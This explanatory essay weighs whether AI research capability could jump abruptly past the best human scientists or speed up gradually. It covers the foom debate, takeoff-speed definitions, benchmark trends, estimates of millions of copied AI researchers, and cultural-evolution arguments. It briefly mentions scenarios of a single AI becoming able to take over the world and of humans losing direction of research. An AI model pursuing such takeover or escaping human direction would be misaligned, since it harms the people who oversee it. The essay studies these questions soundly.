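# Sharp break or gradual acceleration: could AI research capability jump from human level to far beyond it?

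## What would count as a sharp break in research capability?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help make better AI systems by writing code, running experiments and sometimes suggesting what to try next. Researchers disagree about what will happen once these systems do research as well as the best people. Some expect AI to far surpass human scientists within months. Others expect research to speed up over years, because new knowledge also depends on laboratories, institutions and communities of people, which do not all speed up at once.

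Research capability means the ability to choose a worthwhile question, investigate it and produce correct new knowledge. A *sharp break* is a jump from the level of the best human researchers to far beyond it in about a year or less. *Gradual acceleration* is research that speeds up over years while people, AI systems and institutions adapt to one another. The *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, however long that takes.

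Suppose a company finds in January that its AI researchers match its best people. Those who expect a sharp break point out that the company could then copy them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that if running costs stayed near today's, one leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. On this view, the new workforce would build a better AI system, which would make a better workforce, and by the next January the company's scientists would be struggling to follow results they had no part in. Those who expect gradual acceleration can accept that the company would have this workforce but doubt that its research would outrun the scientists so quickly. They expect the AI researchers to compete for the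 same computers to run experiments, wait for training runs that can take three months or more, and get stuck on tasks AI still did badly. After a year, the company would have a faster research program and a better model, but its people could still direct the work and criticize it. Chan and colleagues take the explosive outcome seriously and also list these obstacles.

### Jumps, steep climbs and handovers

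A "break" could mean that one new system jumps to a level of ability that the earlier trend would have reached years later. It could also mean an extremely steep rise, even if the curve is smooth. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such a rise to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but very steep. The essay discusses a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson. He predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The forecast contains no jump, but its last year would probably still count as a sharp break. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety center, treats the speed of a takeoff and its continuity as separate properties.

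Another possible marker is the handover, the moment when people stop directing research. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, where AI did 1% of the research and development work on its own in March 2026, with people supervising only in broad terms, and 26% by August. A company could raise that share to 100% with AI researchers that were merely cheaper than people, and its progress might hardly speed up. A handover could also lag behind capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes research that AI could do at least as well as people at equal cost from research that companies have handed to AI, since regulation or slow adoption may keep people in their jobs. The date of a handover is therefore fairly weak evidence of how fast research is progressing.

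### From Good's argument to the present dispute

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the original argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion.'" As Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Good took for granted that the process repeats, with each system building a successor that is better at building than itself.

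This loop, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more, is now called *recursive self-improvement*. Ord uses the term even when people still do almost all of the work or the gains soon fizzle out, while other writers reserve it for full automation. An *intelligence explosion* is a much stronger claim. Chan and colleagues define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, the sense used from here on. (Cunningham and colleagues use it for a mathematical extreme in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.) The loop does not guarantee an explosion, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Under the growth equations, the loop can fade if each new idea is harder to find than the last or some necessary input runs short.

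In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement. Hanson took Yudkowsky to be predicting that a single AI could go from being unimportant to being able to take over the world in roughly a week. He guessed that this would require about sixty doublings of its capability, and he saw no good reason to expect growth that fast over so wide a range. Yudkowsky answered that he expected some years of development before the critical point, and that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. A two-year foom is slightly too slow to count as a sharp break under the definition above, so the label depends heavily on where one sets the threshold.

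Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later took up the gradualist side of the debate. His 2018 essay on takeoff speeds revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Christiano also gave the dispute its best-known definition. He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, six times the 3.1% that the International Monetary Fund expects for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At 3.1%, output takes about 23 years to double. Even Christiano's slow takeoff then reaches growth of 100% a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow" for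 takeoffs that last decades or centuries and "fast" for those that last minutes to days, as the research group AI Impacts recounts.

AI Impacts also looked for historical cases in which world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. By this measure, a fast takeoff would have no precedent in about five thousand years. This is some evidence for Christiano's expectation, though economic estimates for prehistory are rough and the sample includes only a handful of changes in growth rates.

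Economic output can be a misleading measure of how suddenly AI improves. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts small and accelerates, it hardly affects total output until it is about to overtake the rest. Total output then shoots up, which looks like a fast takeoff even though the technology developed slowly. The reverse can also happen. Suppose merely competent AI spreads through offices and factories and doubles world output in four years, and in the fifth year AI researchers go from matching the best scientists to far surpassing them. That is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition but a sharp break in research capability. Christiano disagreed with the fast camp mostly about the years before very powerful AI, because he expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by the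 time it arrived. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that readers will hear "slow" as "far off" and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

The question returned in 2025 and 2026, when AI began to do AI research in earnest. According to Ord, researchers had used AI in 2016 to find better methods for training neural networks and in 2022 to design more efficient matrix multiplication. By 2026 AI was helping to write the code of new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. The people writing about the idea have changed too. Chan and colleagues wrote their paper with the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They call the evidence for a possible explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed.

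### Single systems and collectives

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about both the speed of acceleration and who or what would do the accelerating. Yudkowsky had in mind one AI project that pulls ahead of everyone, while Hanson thought in terms of whole economies. These questions are separate, since either a single system or a collective could accelerate sharply or gradually. Yudkowsky's later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* includes a section on the difference between local and distributed explosions.

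A single system could produce a sharp break, as Yudkowsky's self-improving AI would if it became more capable quickly enough. A collective could also produce one, as in the January example, where a company's millions of AI researchers divide the work, check each other's results and build their successors. None of them would have to be much smarter than a top human scientist. Ord makes a related point about recent growth models, many of which describe AI labor becoming cheaper and more plentiful. He calls the result a "labour explosion" and says a model of rising intelligence is still missing.

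Hanson uses the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as an example of gradual acceleration through a collective. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, although its work had looked like an ideal start for runaway improvement. Other people brought its inventions to the world. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. One failed attempt by a human team is weak evidence about AI, but it illustrates slow, collective improvement.

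It is also logically possible for a single system to advance gradually. In a hypothetical case, an owner retrains one AI scientist once a year. Each version does slightly better research than the one before and helps a little with the next round of training, and after fifteen years the system has passed every human scientist.

Arguments about one axis therefore do not settle the other. If knowledge comes from communities and never from lone minds, that is a reason to doubt the idea of a lone AI genius. But progress could still be fast, because a million AI researchers who read and correct each other's work might also be a community.

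### How researchers measure AI progress

To recognize a break, researchers need a way to measure the progress that precedes it. One candidate is *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text as accurately as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A 2026 training run with ten times the raw computing power of a 2019 run would therefore have 7,000 times the effective compute. However, the efficiency multiplier depends on the size of the training run. A technique that saves a lot of computing power in a very large run may save little in a small one, so a factor measured at the level of GPT-2 may be wrong for the largest models.

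The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, into one measure of what a model can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical model behind the index, which places the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each benchmark on the same scale. Systems that have taken several benchmarks link the easy tests to the hard ones, so the index can continue after any single test becomes too easy. The paper presents detecting sudden acceleration as one possible use of the method. As with IQ, only the differences between scores are meaningful.

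A single scale assumes that tasks that are hard for one test-taker are hard for another. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, which makes it questionable to place people and AI on the same scale. This is a problem for the dispute about a sharp break, because the break is supposed to start at the human level and the Epoch Capabilities Index has no obvious place to mark that level.

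The evaluation group METR uses working time instead. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR timed people on a set of tasks, averaged the times of those who succeeded, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, had one of 50 minutes. Between those releases, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

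METR is running out of long tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it expanded its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. Within weeks, it called the new set nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report*. METR later estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours," with a plausible range from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only five of the tasks take 16 hours or more. With so few long tasks, the estimates depend more on the statistical model. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that when METR fixed one modeling mistake, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less. The measure is therefore least precise for the models most likely to show a break. It also leaves out choosing the research question, which is part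 of research capability, because each task comes with its question already chosen.

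## Why might AI systems that direct their own research leave human scientists behind?

As long as people choose the research questions, their attention limits how fast the research can go. Suppose people spend one week of a ten-week project deciding what to study and judging the results, and the other nine weeks go into programming and experiments. AI that did those nine weeks of work instantly would make the project ten times faster, but no AI could speed it up further while people still needed their week. If AI also chose the question and judged the results, that limit would disappear.

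People who expect a sharp break therefore care a great deal about AI systems that direct their own research. Their argument has no official version, but it comes down to seven premises:

1. Companies will build AI systems that match the best human researchers at every part of AI research, including the choice of questions.
2. A company can run as many copies of such a system as its computers allow.
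3. The copies can think faster than people, work in parallel and do without rest.
4. The company can pass on whatever one copy learns to all the others.
5. Progress no longer waits for human attention, because the AI systems choose the questions and judge the answers.
6. The extra research improves AI quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and the improved systems do the next round of research.
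7. AI can become far better at research than the best people.

If all seven are true, a sharp break could follow.

The premises about copying, speed and shared learning follow largely from the fact that AI is software. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online exchange, Yudkowsky points out that people cannot read their own source code, or copy themselves and experiment on the copies. He imagines an AI whose owners make its brain 100 times larger by using 100 times as many chips, and which has some thoughts 10,000 times as fast as before. Those numbers are illustrations, but AI does differ from people in that every human physicist has to learn physics from the beginning, while a copy of an AI physicist starts with everything the original knew. The copies would still have to share what they learn later through notes or further training, and they would all have the same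 blind spots.

### How many AI researchers could a company run?

The estimate that one company could run millions of AI researchers comes from a short calculation in the supplement to Chan and colleagues. They divide the amount of text that a company's AI can generate in a day by the amount that a day of research takes. The unit is the *token*, a word or piece of a word. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day:

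10,000,000,000,000 tokens a day ÷ 500,000 tokens per researcher = 20,000,000 researchers

The estimated number of tokens per working day could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million AI researchers. For a company with 5,000 human researchers, the central figure of 20 million would mean 4,000 AI researchers for every person.

The 20 million figure is in working days of research, so the company would need fewer than 20 million copies. A copy running around the clock at the pace of those tests would do three working days of research every 24 hours, so about 7 million copies would be enough. Running the copies faster would not increase the total, because at ten times the speed, the same computing power could run only a tenth as many.

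The calculation depends heavily on running costs staying near today's. If AI as good as the best researchers cost 1,000 times as much to run, the 20 million would shrink to 20,000, still several times the human staff. The calculation also assumes that all the computing power OpenAI uses to run its models goes to research, leaving none for customers. The 500,000 tokens are what the models wrote when given up to eight hours, and an expert-level AI might need more or fewer for a good day's research.

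However, according to Chan and colleagues, the price of running AI at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. If software had caused the whole decline, the same computers could run 100 times as many AI researchers after between eight months and two years. Better hardware caused part of it, so the real time would be longer. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

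A million copies of one model would still contribute less than a million different researchers. Chan and colleagues note that researchers duplicate each other's work, that important research can be hard to divide, and that people have to solve some problems in sequence. Copies of one model might be especially likely to have the same idea at the same time. If the speed of progress rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, 4,000 times as many researchers would make progress about 63 times as fast. Running fewer copies at higher speed could help, because a fast researcher finishes a sequence of steps sooner.

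However, the available estimates do not show this decline. In the growth model that Chan and colleagues use, the pace of progress depends on the amount of research labor raised to some power. A power below one would mean that each additional researcher adds less than the last. The estimate averages 1.4 across three areas of AI research, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. That is hard to believe for millions of copies. Computing power was growing quickly in the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from better computers. Economists have also checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year. The number of AI researchers a company could run is therefore much better established than the value of their work.

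### Is the human range narrow?

An older argument concerns how quickly AI would climb from the level of an ordinary person to that of a great scientist. Yudkowsky defended a scale of intelligence on which the "village idiot" and Einstein stand close together, as AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* recounts. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* calls it the Yudkowsky-Bostrom chart, after Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. All human brains have nearly the same design. If so little separates a dull person from a genius, AI might pass through the whole human range very soon after entering it.

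A comment on *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* offers some support from data that Wechsler published in 1935. For abilities with a natural unit, such as running, the best of a thousand people often did only two or three times as well as the worst. But research has no such unit, and even in running, someone who is only slightly faster can win every race.

Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that the similarity of human brains does not imply that AI will progress rapidly. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. A mechanic could repair one in an afternoon because it already has almost the whole design of a fast car, but an inventor whose first car reaches two miles an hour has about two centuries of work ahead. Differences between people may likewise come largely from harmful mutations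 in a design they all share. If so, we can learn very little from those differences about how hard it is to design a better mind.

Games provide a more direct test. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), chess programs took 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner, in 1957, to a higher rating than every human player, in 2006. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, puts the same progress in Go at more than 30 years, ending in 2017. AI Impacts also found that AI took more than 30 years in draughts and about 20 to go from beginner to high professional level in StarCraft, a video game. Image recognition took only three years, but that covers just the range from untrained to trained people. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein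 Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) called the case that AI crosses the human range slowly "overall very convincing."

The time these crossings took depended on effort and hardware as well as distance. AI research now has far more people and computing power, and recent crossings have been faster. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places groups of people on the kind of scale used for the Epoch Capabilities Index, using only technical and scientific benchmarks. On that scale, AI passed the average person in December 2022, skilled people from other fields in February 2024 and experts in the relevant field in May 2025. When GPT-5 was the strongest model in the data, the trend pointed to AI passing top performers, such as winners of the highest prizes in mathematics, in October 2027, almost five years after it passed the average person.

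On that scale, the average person scores 0.55, the expert 2.54 and the top performer 4.53. The top performer is as far above the expert as the expert is above the average person, so the human range does not look narrow. However, each group's score rests on only a few results, and the comparison changes when the Lab scores skills separately. Its August 2026 update, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, puts AI above every human group on science questions, about level with skilled people from other fields on long practical tasks, and behind experts on abstract puzzles. The science questions mostly reward broad recall. On one test with four options per question, highly educated people from other fields scored 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

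Yudkowsky has since conceded that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from the bottom of the human range to the top. But a sharp break would start at the top of that range, and progress beyond the best human players was gradual in chess and close to a sharp break in Go. The best chess program was rated 2902 in 2006 and 3558 in 2020. At that average pace, it took nearly eight years for the best program to improve enough to beat the earlier one in 89 games out of 100. In Go, AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017, and by October a new version was beating the May version in 89 games out of 100.

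### Would a slightly worse version come first?

Christiano's main reply is that an extremely capable AI would normally follow one that is slightly worse. In his 2018 essay, which he and Yudkowsky discuss, he argues that the slightly worse AI would affect economic growth almost as much. He expects investment to keep the gaps small. If investors would pay a huge sum for an AI that could take over the world, someone would gladly have paid half as much six months earlier for one that could only transform it, and would have made enormous profits in the meantime. He likewise expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it, so progress should look continuous.

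AI research has fit this expectation quite well so far. According to Chan and colleagues, companies were already using AI in much of their research in September 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could finish in hours or days.

Hanson objects to a more specific story, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI software and quickly pulls ahead (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he accepts that machines will probably surpass people at nearly all mental tasks eventually, but finds such a "local explosion" hard to believe. It would require unusually "lumpy" innovation, as *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes him, whereas the machine learning systems he saw were close to each other in ability and improving gradually. He expects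 many small advances, as with Engelbart's tools, though AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records that he allows for a few occasional bigger ones.

This is a strong objection to the story of the small team. It is weaker against a large company with millions of AI systems doing research, because such a company could get ahead by finding many small improvements very quickly, without needing one brilliant idea. Christiano's reply also leaves the timing open, since the slightly worse version could come five years earlier or only five days earlier.

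### How often has technology jumped?

AI Impacts (2019) studied how common sudden jumps have been in the history of technology. Its researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. They then examined 38 measures of progress, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and calculated how many years early each advance came.

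AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures jumps in years of earlier progress. In one example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so it came 95 years early. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least a century of earlier progress, and *robust* if it clearly broke with the trend.

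Twelve of the 38 measures, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump, and ten events caused all of these jumps. AI Impacts had looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. A separate tally, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the post assumes, the share would be 8%.

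The jumps had different causes. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War that could shoot 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile. Its builders seem to have wanted to frighten Parisians and to have accepted poor accuracy in return for range. Nuclear weapons exploited newly discovered physics. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Jumps were much more common in single features of products, such as the size of ships, which averaged 4.6 jumps per measure, compared with 0.7 for the other measures. Research capability is a broad ability, so a jump in it is less likely.

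Transatlantic flight may be the most useful comparison for AI research, which could have a similar threshold. Airplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 one did, crossing at about four times the speed of the fastest passenger ships. In the ten-week project, improvements in programming and experiments could make only a limited difference while people still chose the questions. If AI became reliable enough to choose them too, years of earlier improvements could take full effect at once.

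The survey included two measures of AI, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around the 2012 success of a neural network called AlexNet. Neither jumped even ten years ahead of its earlier trend. But Grace warns that two measures are not many, and the method could miss a sharp break. If AI made ten years' worth of progress in one year, it would be only nine years ahead of the trend, and the researchers counted only jumps of more than ten years.

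They also found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 measures, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees Celsius a year before a breakthrough in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. AI may already have had a similar change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures began to rise faster around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, though the evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics.

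The survey is moderate evidence against a jump in AI. AI Impacts finds the arguments that human-level AI would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so."

### Yudkowsky's answer

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse version would come first but argued that it would have much less effect. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could, but it did not produce much power.

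He compared self-improvement to the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, which depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If that number is 0.999, the reaction dies out, and after 10,000 generations only about one neutron is left for every 22,000 at the start. At 1.001, the number of neutrons instead grows about 22,000-fold, so a tiny difference in the reactor's design decides whether the reaction fades or explodes. Similarly, the gains of an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might fade, while a slightly better one could keep building on its gains.

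Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo, which contained little that was new compared with earlier AI yet played Go far better than the trend predicted. He added that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas had handled a tenth as many transactions, and that chimpanzees, whose brains are very similar to ours, have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. He doubted that money would close such gaps, because the slightly worse AI might not impress a company enough for it to invest heavily.

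These examples show that small improvements can have huge effects, but Yudkowsky chose them for that reason. AI Impacts' survey is better evidence of how often this happens, although its researchers also looked for likely jumps.

The reactor comparison also leaves out how long each generation takes. Ten thousand generations of neutrons pass quickly, but a company whose training runs take three months gets only four generations of AI a year. If each generation were 1.001 times as good as the last, the company's AI would improve by 0.4% in that year. For the AI to become 100 times better in a year, each generation would have to be more than three times as good as the last. Crossing the threshold would therefore lead to a sharp break only if the gains were large or the company could improve its AI without waiting for a new training run.

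### The premise that carries the weight

The narrow range of human ability gives little reason to expect a sharp break, but one could still happen even if a slightly less capable AI system came first. The strongest argument for a sharp break is the growth in research labor. If AI could do everything that the best researchers do, a company would almost certainly have far more research labor than ever before, and human attention would no longer limit its speed. It is still uncertain whether AI can judge which questions are worth asking, and without that ability the company would still have to wait for people to choose them.

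The argument for a sharp break depends mostly on the premise that extra research labor improves AI quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If 20 million AI researchers made progress three times as fast, human scientists could probably still follow the work. If they made progress thirty times as fast, a single year would bring three decades of advances at the old pace, and a sharp break would be very likely.

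## Is knowledge made by single minds or by societies?

The case for a sharp break rests largely on the idea that a company could run millions of AI researchers. But counting researchers treats knowledge as the product of individual minds. If societies produce it, millions of brilliant minds may add much less to research than it seems.

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, made this argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet starts by claiming that a brain can do little by itself. He says that children who grow up in the wild can no longer acquire language when they return to civilization, and that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless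 ape." He argues that most of our intelligence lies outside our heads, in books, computers, mathematics and the rest of civilization. If brainpower were decisive, he reasons, people with extremely high IQs would have extraordinary control over the world, but they don't.

Chollet argues that no single person could build an AI smarter than a person. Civilization may manage it, but only because billions of people have added to its knowledge over thousands of years. An AI slightly smarter than a person would be one more contributor, so he sees no reason to think it could build a better AI by itself. He adds that civilization has long been improving its own problem-solving, yet science has advanced at a steady pace. In his judgment, physicists made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He argues that whenever one part of such a system improves, other parts hold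 it back.

### The collective brain

Research on human evolution supports much of this. People improve the tools and practices they learn from others, and later generations improve them again. *Eureka!*, a review of research on innovation, treats this repeated improvement as the hallmark of *cumulative culture*, knowledge that builds up over generations because people learn from one another. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares the process to a ratchet, which turns forward but not back, because each generation keeps what the last one achieved.

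The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna go further. They hold, according to *Animal and human innovation*, that social learning has driven both our inventiveness and our IQ, and that inventions do not depend on unusually inventive people or on anyone understanding why they work. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* compares a society to a brain, arguing that an innovation does not need a particular innovator, just as a thought does not need a particular neuron. Big leaps mostly come from luck and from combining existing ideas. How fast a society innovates depends on how much its members interact, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how much their ideas and practices vary.

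Teams also produce a growing share of research, as Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi documented in *Science* in 2007. This may be because groups think better than individuals, or only because no one person can learn everything a modern project requires. If the second explanation is right, an AI that had absorbed the whole literature would have less need of specialist colleagues.

### What happened in Tasmania?

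Tasmania is the most famous example of a collective brain, and one that may have shrunk. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia thousands of years ago, and its people later stopped making bone tools. Henrich proposed that the isolated population was too small to maintain its skills. In his model, people try to copy the most skilled person around. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better through luck or a fortunate mistake.

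Suppose that one learner in 200 equals or surpasses the teacher. In a generation of 1,000 learners, there is a 99% chance that at least one will do so and the skill will survive. In a generation of 50 learners who are just as intelligent, the chance is only 22%, and the skill will probably decline.

Critics dispute both the history and the model. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeology that found no general decline, since Tasmanians went on to make more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, the anthropologist Dwight Read pointed to small populations that maintain highly complex technologies, and other researchers found that population size matters much less under more realistic assumptions. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations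 of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) showed that the result also depends on how the modeler defines complexity. Population mattered much less under a definition from the economist Herbert Simon.

Other evidence favors Henrich. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* compared 40 small-scale farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools for getting food, with more parts. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of parts. But better tools can also feed more people, so the tools could have caused the larger populations.

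An experiment with paper planes produced evidence against his view. Participants designed planes after seeing those of one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew farther over successive generations of participants only when each person learned from a single earlier participant, and people who practiced alone improved about as much. Too many examples may have overloaded people's working memory, which would be much less of a problem for an AI that can read hundreds of designs at once.

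Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for a general theory. It would also be an odd reason to expect gradual acceleration, because if larger populations do accumulate knowledge faster, 20 million additional researchers should speed up progress.

### People and chimpanzees

Both sides also appeal to the difference between people and chimpanzees. The AI researcher Richard Ngo states the argument for a fast takeoff in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Humans became far more capable within a few million years of splitting from chimpanzees, which was much faster than earlier progress. Yudkowsky points out that we still share about 95% of our genetic material with chimpanzees. If a modest change in the brain took apes from using simple tools to landing on the Moon, a modest change in AI might have an equally large effect.

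Those who emphasize culture accept that the jump happened but explain it differently. They think our ancestors' brains improved gradually until people could learn from each other well enough for knowledge to outlast the person who discovered it. Before then, most of what an animal learned died with it. Afterward, knowledge could accumulate for thousands of years with hardly any further change in the brain. Chimpanzees also build on what others learn, but to a lesser degree. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes how several chimpanzees, by exploring and watching each other, arrived at a new technique that then spread through their group.

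If culture caused the human jump, AI may not have a similar one ahead of it. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that AI development has no comparable amount of lost learning to recover. Each leading model uses several times the computing power of the one before, so even perfect reuse of everything earlier models learned would change the pace far less than culture did for humans. Companies also already train their models on the written record of human culture.

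Pope's argument is persuasive about training, but AI systems also learn while they work. A copy that spends a week on a difficult bug may discover something useful that the other copies don't know. If companies learned to pass on all such discoveries automatically, AI might go through a smaller version of the human transition.

Christiano doubts the comparison for another reason. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI companies select their models for useful work at every stage. He therefore expects the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee to be far more useful than a chimpanzee. The human case does show that capability can rise very quickly once conditions are right. But brains and culture grew together, and we cannot tell from one case how much each contributed.

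### Could one mind outdo a civilization?

In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky accepts that people depend on their surroundings but disputes that AI would depend on them as much. No person can hold all of science in mind, and scientists communicate through slow speech and writing, so he sees little reason to treat "squishy little brains yelling at each other" as a guide to how AI will develop. Even Einstein had much the same brain as everyone else, so we can learn little from the achievements of geniuses about what a far larger and faster mind could do.

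His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. Generations of players had built up human knowledge of Go, and even the most talented person could not have reinvented it alone. AlphaGo Zero started with no human games and learned by playing against itself. After three days it was far better than any person. This disproves the general claim that no single system can outdo what a civilization has learned about a subject. But Go is unusually well suited to this kind of learning, because it has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can play another game in moments. In chemistry, a researcher has to wait for a reaction to finish, and colleagues may disagree about what the result means.

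Yudkowsky also mentions a game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated on an online forum, led by four chess masters. The crowd had thousands of times as many brains and still lost, so adding brains was clearly a very inefficient way to improve at chess. But Kasparov had studied the games of earlier generations of players, so his victory doesn't show that inherited knowledge is unimportant. It shows that a crowd can use its talent badly.

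Chollet wrote that brains had never been a serious bottleneck in designing AI, which is hard to believe. Yudkowsky imagines running AI researchers' brains 1,000 times as fast without letting them do new physics or biology experiments. He suggests that AI might then progress only 50 times as fast, because the researchers would often wait for their computers. The 50 is a guess, but even a much smaller effect would refute Chollet's claim.

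Yudkowsky has a weaker answer to the steady pace of science. He broadly agrees that science has not sped up recently and attributes this to human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to find inside a unified AI. That could be true, but he offers no evidence for it in the reply. Discoveries may also have become harder to make, in which case AI would face the same difficulty.

### An explosion made of many minds

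Chollet used the social nature of intelligence to argue that an explosion is impossible. In a *Science* essay, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) start from nearly the same idea but expect an explosion anyway. They think the image of a single, godlike machine mind is "almost certainly wrong." In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, but the system he served was in a sense more intelligent than he was.

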